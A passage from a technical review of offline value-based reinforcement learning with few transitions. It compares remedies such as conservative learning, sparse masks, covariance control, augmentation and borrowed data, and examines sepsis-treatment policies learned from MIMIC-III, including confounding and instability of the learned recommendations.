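| *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* | Growing, online | Yes, for deep networks |
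| Voelcker and colleagues | Growing, online | Yes, and on the policy's own actions |
| Arnob and colleagues | Fixed, 5,000 to 1 million transitions | No, only the policy's actions |
| Park and colleagues | Fixed, several sizes | No, only scores and the policy's errors |

Measurements are missing for deep Q-functions trained to convergence on a few thousand fixed transitions. Li and colleagues came closest, because their buffer was small at the start of each run, and they found that validation TD error tended to become high early in training. The missing case would be straightforward to test in a simulator. An experimenter could record 5,000 transitions for training and a much larger set from the same behaviour policy for testing, then compute the TD error on both sets against the same frozen targets in every round. The difference between the two errors would closely estimate the generalisation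 gap, without any effect from moving targets.

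## Ways to learn from few transitions

A Q-function trained on few transitions can go wrong for three reasons, and most remedies address only one of them. The targets at recorded state-action pairs are noisy, and a handful of visits is too few to average out the noise. Other pairs are missing from the dataset, so their values are extrapolated. The maximum in the target then tends to select overestimates, which spread to the values of earlier decisions.

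Keeping unrecorded treatments out of the maximum does nothing for a good treatment that happened to fail on all three patients who received it. Early stopping, which brought only a modest gain in Fu and colleagues' tests, limits how closely a network fits the noise but cannot supply a missing pair. The main families of remedies compare as follows:

| Remedy | Noise at recorded pairs | Missing pairs | The maximum |
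|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative and in-sample learning | Little effect | Avoids relying on them | Keeps most unrecorded actions out |
| Sparse networks | Limit how closely the network fits it | No new information | No direct effect |
| Weaker coupling between successive estimates | Little effect | Steadier extrapolation | Less feedback through the targets |
| Symmetry and other augmentation | Can pool related visits | Fills some | No direct effect |
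| Data from a related domain | Averages over more visits | Fills them, with some bias | Fewer extreme estimates |

### Caution about unrecorded actions

Most offline algorithms focus on the maximum over actions in the temporal-difference target. *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and Its Neighborhood* (Yao, Lei and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into three groups. Policy constraints, as in TD3-BC, keep the policy close to the recorded actions. Value penalties, as in conservative Q-learning (CQL), lower the value estimates of actions that the dataset does not support. In-sample learning, as in implicit Q-learning (IQL), computes the targets from recorded actions only.

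IQL approximates a maximum over actions without evaluating any unrecorded ones. It trains a second network, $V$, to predict the value of each state from the Q-values of recorded actions. The training error is weighted by $\tau$ when the Q-value is above $V$ and by $1-\tau$ when it is below. Suppose a state has two equally common recorded actions with Q-values of 10 and 0. With $\tau = 0.5$, $V$ settles at the average, 5. With $\tau = 0.9$, it settles at 9, because 0.9 × (10 − 9) = 0.1 × (9 − 0). The target for the preceding decision's Q-value is then its reward plus $\gamma V(s')$.

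If the value of 10 came from one lucky patient, $V$ will be too high. For a learner with a policy constraint, Yao and colleagues prove a bound with separate terms for the two problems. The sampling error term shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, and the term for overestimating unrecorded actions shrinks as the policy moves closer to the recorded one. A tighter constraint therefore reduces the overestimation but not the sampling error.

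Strong caution can also hurt, especially on a small dataset. *Less Is More* (Qiao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of CQL whose penalty grows with the chi-squared divergence between the learned policy and the behaviour policy. If the learned policy always gives the same treatment in a state, the divergence there is $1/p - 1$, where $p$ is that treatment's share of the recorded decisions in that state. The divergence is 9 for a treatment with a 10% share and 99 for one with a 1% share.

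These shares reflect the doctors' habits in a large dataset, but in a small one they are partly due to chance. A treatment that doctors give to one patient in ten has a 73% chance of being absent from three recorded decisions, and the divergence is then infinite however good the treatment is. A neural network softens this effect by generalising between similar states, but Qiao and colleagues warn that conservative methods assume good coverage and, without it, hold the policy back where it most needs to improve.

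In-sample learning has the same weakness if none of the recorded actions is good. *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) allows a little extrapolation. Its target gives a weight of $\lambda$ to the best value among actions close to the recorded ones, and $1-\lambda$ to the best value among the recorded actions. Each backup then multiplies an extrapolation error by $\lambda\gamma$ instead of $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.25$, an error of 10 shrinks to about 0.6 after two steps, whereas an ordinary target would leave 9.8.

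### Training a twentieth of the network

Caution about unrecorded actions does not stop a network from fitting the noise at recorded ones. In *Sparse-Reg*, Arnob, Fujimoto and Precup limit this fitting by setting most of a network's weights to zero and training the rest. To decide which weights to keep, they estimate how much the training loss $L$ would change if a weight $\theta$ were zero. That change is roughly the weight times the slope of the loss, so each weight gets the score

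$$S(\theta) = \left|\, \theta\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} \,\right|$$

A weight of 0.5 with a slope of 0.02 scores 0.01, while a weight of 0.01 with a slope of 0.5 scores only 0.005.

The procedure computes the loss and its gradients on a batch of transitions, then ranks the weights by score. A mask multiplies the highest-scoring weights by 1 and all the others by 0. The Q-network and the policy network each have a mask computed from their own loss, and each target network uses the mask of the network it copies. For the first 200,000 gradient steps, the algorithm recomputes the masks every 5,000 steps, scoring every weight again so that a discarded weight can return. The masks stay fixed for the remaining 800,000 steps. In a comparison using IQL, refreshing the masks worked better than keeping the initial ones.

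With 5,000 or 10,000 transitions, the experimenters kept 5% of the weights. With 50,000 or 100,000, they kept 25%. They added the masks to IQL, TD3-BC and AWAC, which uses weighted copying. On 10,000 transitions from D4RL's expert recordings, the average returns over five training runs changed as follows:

| Algorithm | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 218 → 8,522 | 908 → 2,120 | 224 → 4,928 |
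| TD3-BC | 199 → 1,038 | 1,128 → 1,861 | 193 → 3,121 |
| AWAC | −485 → 8,735 | 204 → 2,142 | 44 → 4,597 |

D4RL's reference expert earns about 4,590 on Walker2d, so the masks raised IQL's return from about 5% of the expert's to slightly above the expert's. With only 5,000 transitions, the masks still raised IQL's return on Walker2d from 323 to 3,988. The gains shrink as the dataset grows. On medium-quality HalfCheetah data, the masks raised IQL's return from 2,810 to 4,653 with 10,000 transitions, but only from 4,895 to 4,924 with 100,000. The results for datasets that mix several policies are hard to use because the published table has identical figures for HalfCheetah and Hopper.

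The right share of weights depends heavily on the amount of data. IQL's returns on HalfCheetah expert recordings were:

| Transitions | 1% kept | 5% kept | 25% kept | 50% kept | 80% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 109 | 2,454 | −323 | −17 | −183 |
| 10,000 | 290 | 8,522 | 92 | −280 | −280 |
| 50,000 | 52 | 9,939 | 10,645 | 8,538 | 6,686 |
| 100,000 | 544 | 10,574 | 11,117 | 10,988 | 10,728 |

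With 10,000 transitions, only one of the five settings worked at all. The experimenters identified it by running the policies in a simulator, which a team with only a dataset cannot do. The sweep covers one robot, but the same 5% setting also worked on Hopper and Walker2d, so a team might be able to reuse a setting from a similar simulated task.

Using a smaller network also reduces the number of weights, but it worked much less well than the masks on HalfCheetah. With 5,000 transitions, IQL scored 20 with the usual layers of 256 units, −404 with 128 units and 181 with 64, compared with 2,455 with the masks. On Hopper, both smaller networks did worse than the full one.

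The number of weights cannot explain this result. A Q-network for HalfCheetah with two hidden layers of 256 units has about 71,700 weights, and the mask keeps about 3,600 of them. A network with layers of 64 units has about 5,600 weights, more than the masked network, yet it scored far lower. Arnob, Fujimoto and Precup suggest that the mask picks out the connections that matter for the task from the many in a large network. Their masks also did better than weight decay, two kinds of normalisation, and dropout, which switches off random units during training.

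Higher returns do not prove that the Q-function overfits less. The direct evidence of reduced overfitting comes from behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy recorded actions and uses no Q-function. With 50,000 transitions, the sparse network had a lower held-out error than both the plain network and one with an L1 penalty on the size of its weights. The plain network's held-out error rose most clearly in runs with only 5,000 or 10,000 transitions.

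Part of IQL's improvement may come from the same source, since IQL also learns its policy by copying recorded actions, weighted by their estimated values. The main results use masks on both the Q-network and the policy network, so they cannot show how much each mask contributed. The policy network is a likely source of the improvement on expert data, where copying actions accurately is enough for a high score.

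### Wide networks on small datasets

Training 5% of the weights seems to contradict *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, in which wider Q-networks had lower TD errors on both training and held-out transitions. But its agents were online and kept collecting data, and its networks were regularised and had residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Architecture affected scaling in *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Different Q-network designs performed fairly similarly at about 3 million parameters, but at 33 million and 139 million, most of the dense ones got much worse on two difficult walking tasks, and those without residual connections collapsed.

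A sparse network can be wide and still have few weights. *In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network* (2024) reports an online experiment on Atari games that tripled the width of a network's convolutional layers and then gradually removed its smallest weights during training. Removing 90% or 95% of the weights improved performance by 33%. Tripling the width multiplies the weights in those layers by about nine, so after a 95% cut those layers had fewer than half as many active weights as in the original network.

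Which weights a network keeps may matter less than how many it keeps. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a fixed random mask, drawn before training, to separate the effect of sparsity from the effect of selecting good connections. It reports that networks with this mask can be scaled up further than dense ones.

*On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (2026) also helps to reconcile the findings with a theoretical result that splits the error of a trained Q-network into three parts. The first measures how well training fits the recorded targets, given the network's internal features. The second measures the best fit those features allow over the whole domain, and its bound includes $1/m$ and $1/n$, where $m$ is the network's width and $n$ the number of records. The third is the statistical error of generalizing from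 the dataset to the domain. It shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ and grows with the complexity of the functions the network can represent.

Widening a network from 256 units to 4,096 reduces $1/m$ from 0.0039 to 0.0002. With 5,000 transitions, $1/n$ is also 0.0002, so still wider networks would gain little from better features. For the same complexity, the statistical part is 200 times as large with 5,000 transitions as with a million. A wide network could therefore help an online agent with millions of transitions but harm an offline one with a few thousand, unless a mask or another regulariser limits its complexity.

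This explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not test it. *Sparse-Reg* compared dense networks of 64, 128 and 256 units, while the online study varied the width from 256 to 4,096, so the ranges overlap only at 256. Small dense networks were a poor choice in both studies. A decisive experiment would train regularised residual Q-networks of several widths, with and without masks, on the same 5,000 transitions, and measure the held-out TD error against shared frozen targets.

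### Successive estimates that move together

Qiao and colleagues identify a different problem with the squared TD error. The TD error is the difference between a target and an estimate, and the variance of a difference is smaller when the two quantities move together. Suppose small changes in a network's internal features shift the estimates for two successive state-action pairs by random amounts, each with a standard deviation of 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the variance of the TD error is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 if the shifts are uncorrelated, and (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if they are identical. Training can therefore reduce the squared TD error by making the network respond the same way to both pairs, without making either estimate more accurate.

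In general, with $A$ and $B$ for the variance of the network's sensitivity at the next pair and the current pair, and $C$ for their covariance, they derive the approximation

$$\mathrm{Var}[\delta] \approx \gamma^2 k'^2 A + k^2 B - 2\gamma k k' C$$

where $k'$ and $k$ are the sizes of the shifts. Minimising the loss pushes $A$ and $B$ down, which makes the Q-function smoother, and pushes $C$ up. A high covariance is dangerous because an update that raises an estimate then tends to raise its target too. This resembles the self-excitation that Yue and colleagues hold responsible for runaway values. In Qiao and colleagues' training runs, a smaller $C$ went with better scores, as the theory predicts. But larger values of $A$ and $B$ also went with better scores, which fits awkwardly with the idea that shrinking them helps.

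Clustered Cross-Covariance Control (C4) computes the network's sensitivity at the current and next state-action pairs of each transition, then groups transitions with similar sensitivities. It draws each training batch from a single group, which removes the covariance between the two sensitivities that arises from differences between groups. Suppose both sensitivities are +1 for every transition in one group and −1 for every transition in another. Their covariance is 1 in an evenly mixed batch and 0 in a batch from one group. An added penalty reduces the covariance that remains within groups. The guarantee applies to each batch separately, but successive batches still come from different groups and update the same network.

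Qiao and colleagues tested C4 on 10,000 transitions per task, about 1% of the usual D4RL datasets. Their comparison includes TSRL, which exploits the fact that many physical movements can run backwards in time, and BPPO, which limits how far each update may change the policy. The average scores, with a reference expert at 100, were:

| Tasks | C4 | Best competitor | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
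| Simulated walking and running | 75.7 | 57.2 (TSRL) | 46.0 | 41.4 |
| Ant mazes | 27.0 | 22.0 (TSRL) | 10.7 | 21.4 |
| Two-dimensional mazes | 126.9 | 120.6 (BPPO) | 57.4 | 103.6 |
| Robot hand | 21.6 | 23.1 (BPPO) | 7.3 | 15.2 |

C4 is added to other algorithms. It improved both CQL and TD3-BC more consistently than layer normalisation did, and more than DR3, which penalises similarity between the features of successive state-action pairs.

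*Sparse-Reg* also includes results for 10,000 expert transitions, and D4RL's reference scores put the two sets of results on one scale:

| Task | IQL in *Sparse-Reg* | The same with masks | IQL in Qiao and colleagues | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4.0 | 70.9 | −1.1 | 75.8 |
| Hopper | 28.5 | 65.8 | 60.9 | 107.0 |
| Walker2d | 4.8 | 107.3 | 16.2 | 109.5 |

Plain IQL scored more than twice as high on Hopper in one paper as in the other, with the same amount of expert data. The two teams may have used different transitions or settings. The discrepancy is so large that C4's lead on Hopper is not good evidence that it is the better method. The scores also don't show whether either method reduces the gap between training and held-out TD error.

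### Symmetry and invented transitions

Some problems have a known structure that gives information about pairs missing from the dataset. Weltevrede and colleagues studied this with their two-jointed robot arm, whose task is the same whichever way its base is turned. They recorded data in one orientation, rotated the observations by multiples of 90 degrees, and tested the policy in other orientations.

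The usual way to use rotated copies is to add them to the training data. The alternative is a consistency loss, which penalises the policy network for giving different outputs on an observation and its rotated copy, whether or not the outputs are any good. IQL's average returns over 20 training runs, where 1 is about the maximum, were:

| Data | No augmentation | Copies in the training data | Consistency loss |
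|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Suboptimal | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

The consistency loss beat the added copies by 0.28 on the mixed data and 0.24 on the suboptimal data, but by only 0.04 on the expert data. The experimenters suggest that a consistent policy matters more than an accurate one in this setting. Augmenting only the policy's training worked at least as well as augmenting the Q-function's too, so this experiment gives little evidence that augmentation corrects errors in the Q-function.

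*Equivariant Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes networks with built-in rotation symmetry, so they do not have to learn it from rotated copies of the data. This improved two common offline algorithms on robot manipulation tasks, particularly with small datasets.

A symmetry can also reduce noise by letting the learner pool related visits, so that three visits in each of four orientations count as twelve. But rotating three transitions into four orientations only repeats the same three chance outcomes, so the copies do not count as twelve visits. The method also works only if the designer knows the symmetry in advance.

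Trajectories can also be used to create new transitions. In *Trajectory-Level Data Augmentation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Schmähling, Burkhardt and Windisch (2026) consider positioning tasks such as aligning a lens, where a scripted controller often takes a roundabout route. If it moves by (2, 1) and then by (2, −1), their method gives the learner a single action of (4, 0) from the starting point. This shortcut reaches the same end point if movement is a fixed linear function of the action. If the machinery distorts movements, they prove that the shortcut still helps as long as the gain in value is large enough compared with the length of the detour. Their full method also tries such shortcuts while the controller is collecting data, so it is not purely offline.

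A learned simulator can generate transitions with fewer assumptions about the task. In *Beyond Static Datasets*, Agand and Chen (2026) used one and discarded any transitions that looked unlike the recorded data or for which the simulator's predictions seemed uncertain. On data from random policies, their method's average score was 23.0, compared with 18.7 for ReBRAC, an algorithm of the same kind that doesn't use generated transitions. On expert data, their method scored 102.4 and ReBRAC scored 106.1. Removing the filter for resemblance to the recorded data reduced their method's performance by 61%.

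The comparison with ReBRAC favours the new method because Agand and Chen trained the simulator on expert, medium and random recordings together, while ReBRAC learned from one dataset at a time. Some of the gain on random data may therefore come from the other datasets. Agand and Chen also used D4RL's standard datasets, so the results do not show how well such a simulator would work with a few thousand transitions.

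### Weighting borrowed data

Instead of inventing transitions, a hospital with few patients could borrow another hospital's records, or transitions from a simulator. The borrowed data reduce noise and fill gaps, but they come from a domain where the same treatment may have different results. Chen and colleagues analyse how much weight they should have. Let $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ be the small local dataset and $\mathcal{D}'$ the large borrowed one. In each round of fitted Q-iteration, the learner minimises a weighted sum of the two TD errors:

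$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{E}_{\hat{\mathcal{D}}}(Q) + \lambda\,\mathcal{E}_{\mathcal{D}'}(Q)$$

With $\lambda = 0$ it uses only the local data, and with $\lambda = 1$ only the borrowed data.

If the Q-function is a table, the best entry for each pair is a blend of the average local target $\bar{y}(s,a)$ and the exact Bellman backup in the other domain, $\mathcal{B}'Q^k(s,a)$:

$$Q_\lambda(s,a) = (1-w)\,\bar{y}(s,a) + w\,\mathcal{B}'Q^k(s,a), \qquad w = \frac{\lambda P_{\mathcal{D}'}(s,a)}{(1-\lambda)N(s,a)/N + \lambda P_{\mathcal{D}'}(s,a)}$$

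The blend relies less on the borrowed data for pairs with more local visits, even though $\lambda$ is the same for every pair. Suppose the borrowed data cover 250 pairs equally often, the local dataset has 500 transitions, and $\lambda = 0.5$. A pair with no local visits takes its value entirely from the borrowed data. The borrowed share $w$ is 0.67 with one local visit, 0.5 with two, and 0.25 with six.

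The local average varies by chance around the correct backup, and its variance is the target variance divided by the number of visits. Chen and colleagues assume that the borrowed dataset is large enough to have no sampling error, but its backup differs from the correct local one by a fixed amount. Because the chance errors average zero, a blend with weight $w$ on the borrowed backup has an expected squared error of $(1-w)^2$ times the local average's variance plus $w^2$ times the squared difference.

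To bound the error over all pairs, Chen and colleagues use the worst case of each. The variance term $\varsigma$ is the largest such variance among the recorded pairs. The bias term $\xi$ is the largest squared difference between the two domains' backups. For a recorded pair, let $\beta$ be the ratio of its frequency in the local dataset to its frequency in the borrowed one. Its borrowed share is then $w = \lambda/(\lambda + \beta(1-\lambda))$. Let $w_l$ and $w_u$ be the shares at the smallest and largest ratios, and $C$ the probability of the rarest pair in the local domain. On average over the sampled next states, the expected TD error of $Q_\lambda$ exceeds the lowest possible one by at most

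$$(1-w_u)^2\,\varsigma + w_l^2\,\xi + e^{-NC}\,\xi$$

The last term accounts for pairs missing from the local dataset. With 500 transitions and 250 equally likely pairs, $e^{-NC}$ is about 0.14. If the rarest pair has a probability of one in 100,000, $e^{-NC}$ is about 0.995, so the bound includes nearly all of $\xi$ whatever weight the learner chooses.

If the frequency ratio is the same number $\beta$ for every recorded pair, the sum is smallest at

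$$\lambda^* = \frac{\beta\varsigma}{\beta\varsigma+\xi}$$

The weight on borrowed data should therefore be large when local estimates are noisy and small when the two domains differ a lot. Since the missing-pair term does not contain $\lambda$, it does not affect the best weight.

### A worked example

Take again the treatment that leads one patient in ten to a state worth 10, with a discount factor of 0.9. Its correct value is 0.9 and the variance of its targets is 7.29, so three local visits give $\varsigma = 2.43$. Suppose that in another hospital the same treatment succeeds for 21% of patients. The backup there is about 1.9, so $\xi$ is 1. With $\beta = 1$, the best weight on the borrowed data is 2.43/3.43 = 0.71. Leaving aside the term for missing pairs, the bounds are:

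| Local visits | $\varsigma$ | Best weight on borrowed data | Bound at the best weight | Local data only | Equal weights | Borrowed data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.43 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2.43 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.243 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 300 | 0.024 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 1 |

The best weight equals the bound only because $\xi$ is 1. With three visits, blending reduces the bound by more than two thirds compared with using the local data alone. With 300 visits, the borrowed data are almost useless, and weighting the two datasets equally makes the bound about ten times as large.

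A wrong guess about the other hospital can greatly increase the error. If the treatment succeeds there for 54% of patients, its backup is about 4.9 and $\xi$ is 16. A learner that still uses a weight of 0.71 has an error of about 8.2, more than three times the error from using the three local visits alone.

Repeated rounds complicate the choice. Chen and colleagues also bound how far the Q-function can end up from $Q^*$. When the frequency ratio is constant, the part of this bound that depends on the weight is

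$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left((1-w)\sqrt{\varsigma_{\max}} + w\sqrt{\xi_{\max}}\right)$$

where the subscripts mark the largest values over all rounds. This expression is a straight line in $w$, so it is always smallest at one end, with only local or only borrowed data. If the example's values held in every round, $\sqrt{\varsigma}$ would be 1.56 and $\sqrt{\xi}$ would be 1, and the bound would favour borrowed data alone. It adds the two errors as though they always pointed in the same direction, so it does not show that blending is useless. But the formula for the best weight is optimal only for a single round.

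### Tests on games and simulated robots

Chen and colleagues tested the predictions on Procgen, a set of video games that generate their levels from numbered seeds. The local data came from levels 100–199 and contained 1,000, 2,500 or 4,000 transitions. The borrowed data always contained 40,000 transitions, from levels 0–99, 25–124 or 50–149. They trained CQL and IQL on five games with weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

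With 1,000 local transitions and borrowed levels 0–99, the best weight was something other than 0, 0.5 or 1 in eight of the ten combinations of game and algorithm. In the other two, both in the game Dodgeball, equal weights did best. Eight is only modestly above chance. Four of the seven weights tested were values other than 0, 0.5 or 1, so picking one at random would give between five and six such cases in ten. The scores are also noisy, so the highest-scoring weight in each combination may not be the best one.

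The trends are more convincing. Averaged over the five games, the best weights on the borrowed data were:

| Local transitions | Borrowed levels | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0–99 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 25–124 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 50–149 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 2,500 | 50–149 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 4,000 | 50–149 | 0.38 | 0.46 |

The best weight rose when the borrowed levels were closer to the local ones and fell when the local dataset was larger, as the theory predicts.

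Borrowing data from a source closer to the local domain often improved scores more than adding local data did. In the game Miner, with 1,000 local transitions, IQL's average score over all seven weights doubled from 3.6 to 7.2 when the borrowed data came from levels 50–149 instead of 0–99. Quadrupling the local data then raised it only to 8.2. However, half of levels 50–149 are also local levels, so some of the borrowed transitions came from the local domain.

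The experimenters repeated the test with IQL on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and HumanoidStandup. They created the borrowed data by reducing gravity and friction by 5%, 10% or 15%. The local datasets had 3,000 to 10,000 transitions and the borrowed ones 80,000 or 100,000. With the least similar source and the smallest local dataset, the best weight on both robots was again a value other than 0, 0.5 or 1. The best weight also shifted in the predicted directions.

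These experiments support the direction of the effects but do not test the formula. The theory covers the tabular case, while the experiments used neural networks. Chen and colleagues did not measure $\varsigma$ or $\xi$, because that requires knowing the full domains. Instead, they varied the amount of data and the overlap between levels, and assumed that $\varsigma$ and $\xi$ changed accordingly. Almost any sensible theory would also predict that a learner needs less borrowed data when it has more of its own.

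Chen and colleagues accept that a team probably can't compute the best weight in practice. Other methods, such as H2O, weight each borrowed transition by how likely it would be in the local domain, but this likelihood also has to come from the small dataset. A team could instead try several weights and compare the results on held-out local transitions, using the same frozen targets for each weight, but this leaves fewer transitions to learn from.

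## Healthcare and driving

A team has to know what its own data lack before choosing among these methods. Healthcare and driving data are scarce in different ways. Hospitals have few patients for each treatment in each condition. Recorded driving can include millions of transitions but almost none from the moments before a collision.

### Transitions per treatment in the AI Clinician

The AI Clinician is a policy for treating sepsis that Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They used 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays in Boston. They divided each patient's data into four-hour steps and clustered the steps into 750 states using 48 measurements. The actions were the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, and the reward was 100 if the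 patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

From 80% of the patients, they counted how often each action led from one state to another, then solved the resulting decision process. Apart from rare transitions, which they excluded, this gives the same Q-function as running fitted Q-iteration with a table until it converges. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics, give an average trajectory of 14.42 steps, which allows a count:

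| Quantity | Number |
|---|---|
| Patients used for training | 13,666 |
| Deaths among them | 2,635 |
| Transitions | about 197,000 |
| State-action cells (750 × 25) | 18,750 |
| Transitions per state | about 263 |
| Transitions per cell | about 10.5 |

A similar cohort in *Reinforcement Learning with Heterogeneous Data* (2022) has 278,598 data points, or about 15 per cell.

Doctors choose some actions much more often than others. In another MIMIC-III sepsis cohort, described in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications* (2023), the most common action, the lowest dose range of both drugs, made up 27.1% of decisions, and the least common made up 1.9%. In a state with 263 transitions, those shares amount to 71 decisions and 5. The shares also vary between states, because doctors rarely give the highest doses to a stable patient or withhold vasopressors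 from one in shock, so many state-action pairs must have even fewer transitions. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), a simulated environment built from about 17,000 MIMIC-III sepsis patients, allows an action in a state only if doctors chose it there a minimum number of times. The designers removed states that had no such action.

Komorowski and colleagues took a similar precaution by excluding transitions seen fewer than five times. In their reply, they report that more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment in 513 of the 750 states, which is good evidence that the policy avoids untried treatments. But in the other 237 states, the recommendation is based on at most 5% of the decisions, or about 13 in an average state. A death rate of 22.5% measured on 13 patients has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Bootstrapping reduces the noise, because the value of each next state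 is estimated from all the patients who reached it, but the policy still picks the highest of several poorly measured values.

### One outcome per patient

In the AI Clinician's training data, only the last transition of each stay has a non-zero reward, so about 7% of transitions show directly whether a patient lived. The target for every other transition is the discounted value of the next state. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) argues that a reward for survival alone is less prone to misspecification than one based on a severity score, but that because it is sparse, learning is less efficient and estimates of a policy's value have higher variance. Dividing the same stays into one-hour steps would quadruple the number of transitions, but the data would still contain 2,635 deaths.

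Transitions from one stay also depend on each other. Suppose a patient is unusually resilient in a way that none of the 48 measurements captures. At each of 14 steps, this patient's next state will tend to be better than a typical patient's. The 14 sampling errors will then tend to have the same sign, and because a value error sums the errors along a path, they accumulate instead of cancelling.

The cost depends on how much of the noise belongs to the patient. If a share $\rho$ of the variance is common to all $m$ transitions of a stay, each patient contributes as much to an overall average as

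$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent transitions. For the AI Clinician's 13,666 training patients, with $m = 14.42$, this gives:

| Share of the noise that belongs to the patient | Equivalent independent transitions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 197,000 |
| 10% | 84,000 |
| 50% | 26,000 |
| 100% | 13,666 |

The true share is unknown but unlikely to be zero, so a bound that assumes independent transitions, like the one by Chen and colleagues, is too optimistic if $N$ is the number of recorded steps.

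Deep learning algorithms usually shuffle transitions before training so that successive gradient steps do not all use data from the same patient. Shuffling only changes the order of the data, so the resilient patient's 14 transitions still all reflect the same luck.

Dependence between transitions also makes a random validation split unreliable. If a team holds out a random 20% of transitions, almost all of them will come from patients who also appear in the training data. A flexible network can identify these patients from age, weight and slowly changing blood values, so its validation TD error will be misleadingly low. Komorowski and colleagues avoided this by holding out 3,417 whole admissions.

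### What the recorded state leaves out

More patients would reduce sampling noise but would not help with confounding, which arises when something outside the recorded state influences both the treatment and the outcome. An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose one state mixes equal numbers of moderately and severely ill patients:

| | Moderately ill | Severely ill |
|---|---|---|
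| Share whom doctors treat | 20% | 80% |
| Deaths if treated | 8% | 40% |
| Deaths if untreated | 10% | 50% |

The drug helps both groups, but most treated patients are severely ill, so 33.6% of treated patients die, compared with 18% of untreated ones. A Q-function that takes only the shared state as input will learn that the drug nearly doubles mortality. This Q-function has the lowest expected TD error of any function of that state, and with enough patients its generalisation gap is close to zero. Testing on held-out patients cannot reveal the mistake because doctors treated them in the same way.

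Real sepsis data show signs of this. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) reports that grouping different kinds of patients into the same state biases the learned policy towards inaction. To make the states more uniform, it weights the measurements by how strongly they relate to treatments and outcomes before clustering.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) reports that learned policies recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat most such patients aggressively and many die anyway, while the data contain almost no untreated ones. An algorithm can then rate the rarely tried option above treatments with known poor results. This extrapolation explains the recommendations as well as confounding does, and both probably contribute.

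In another test by Gottesman and colleagues, the algorithm could decide only when to put a patient on a ventilator, and it ventilated patients noticeably more often than doctors did. The overuse disappeared when the algorithm could also choose fluids and vasopressors. They conclude that it had identified patients who needed more care and taken the only action available. The overuse came from the design of the problem, so more data would not have fixed it.

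### Policies that change with the analysis

If a Q-function captured real differences between treatments, small changes in the analysis should leave most recommendations unchanged. Gottesman and colleagues clustered 19,275 sepsis patients' measurements into 100 states, learned a policy, and repeated the procedure four times with different random starting points for the clustering. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement with the original fell to 14%. Choosing at random among 25 treatments would give 4% agreement.

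The policies could disagree because each clustering loses different information, or because of sampling noise. At 13 steps per patient, 100 states leave about 100 decisions for each combination of state and treatment, so a death rate of 21% has a standard error of 4 points. If the 25 treatments differ by less than that, regrouping the patients will change how the treatments rank. A team could separate the two causes by keeping the clusters fixed and refitting the policy on random resamples of whole patients, since any disagreement would then come from noise alone.

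Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, ran a wider test with a neural network. They used 7,956 MIMIC-III patients and one-hour steps, and a second network compressed each patient's history into a state. The reward at each step was the change in the predicted odds of dying within 30 days. They varied one choice at a time and compared the treatments that the resulting policies recommended on test patients:

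| Change | Effect on the learned policy |
|---|---|
| Leave past treatments out of the state | Average recommended vasopressor doses 1.6 to 1.8 times as high, fluids 1.7 to 3.1 times |
| Four-hour steps instead of one-hour steps | Non-zero vasopressor doses 40% more frequent |
| Long-term reward instead of short-term | More high fluid doses, and more variation between random seeds |
| Different network for compressing histories | Fluids recommended significantly more often |
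| Different random seed | Similar estimated value, but different vasopressor doses |

The effect of leaving out past treatments has a plausible medical explanation. Too much fluid harms patients over time, and a policy that doesn't take into account how much a patient has already received will underestimate the harm of giving more. All three earlier deep-learning studies of sepsis that Lu and colleagues compare with theirs left out this history.

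The result for random seeds fits overfitting better. Five networks trained on the same patients with the same settings learned policies that had similar estimated values but chose different treatments. Either a small dataset that leaves many cells unconstrained or a disease with several equally good treatment strategies would produce this pattern, and the study cannot tell which did. In the experiment with long-term rewards, Lu and colleagues stopped training after 15,000 steps instead of 100,000 "to prevent over-fitting". They do not report TD errors on training and test patients, so the effect of stopping early is unknown.

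They also found that their policies gave vasopressors to patients with mild organ dysfunction five to seven times as often as doctors, and rarely gave the sickest patients the maximum doses that doctors commonly use. They suspect the cause is extrapolation beyond current practice or a failure to adjust for how ill the patients were.

### Scoring a policy on past patients

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from the records of patients whom doctors treated in their own way. Many methods for this use importance sampling, which gives each patient a weight:

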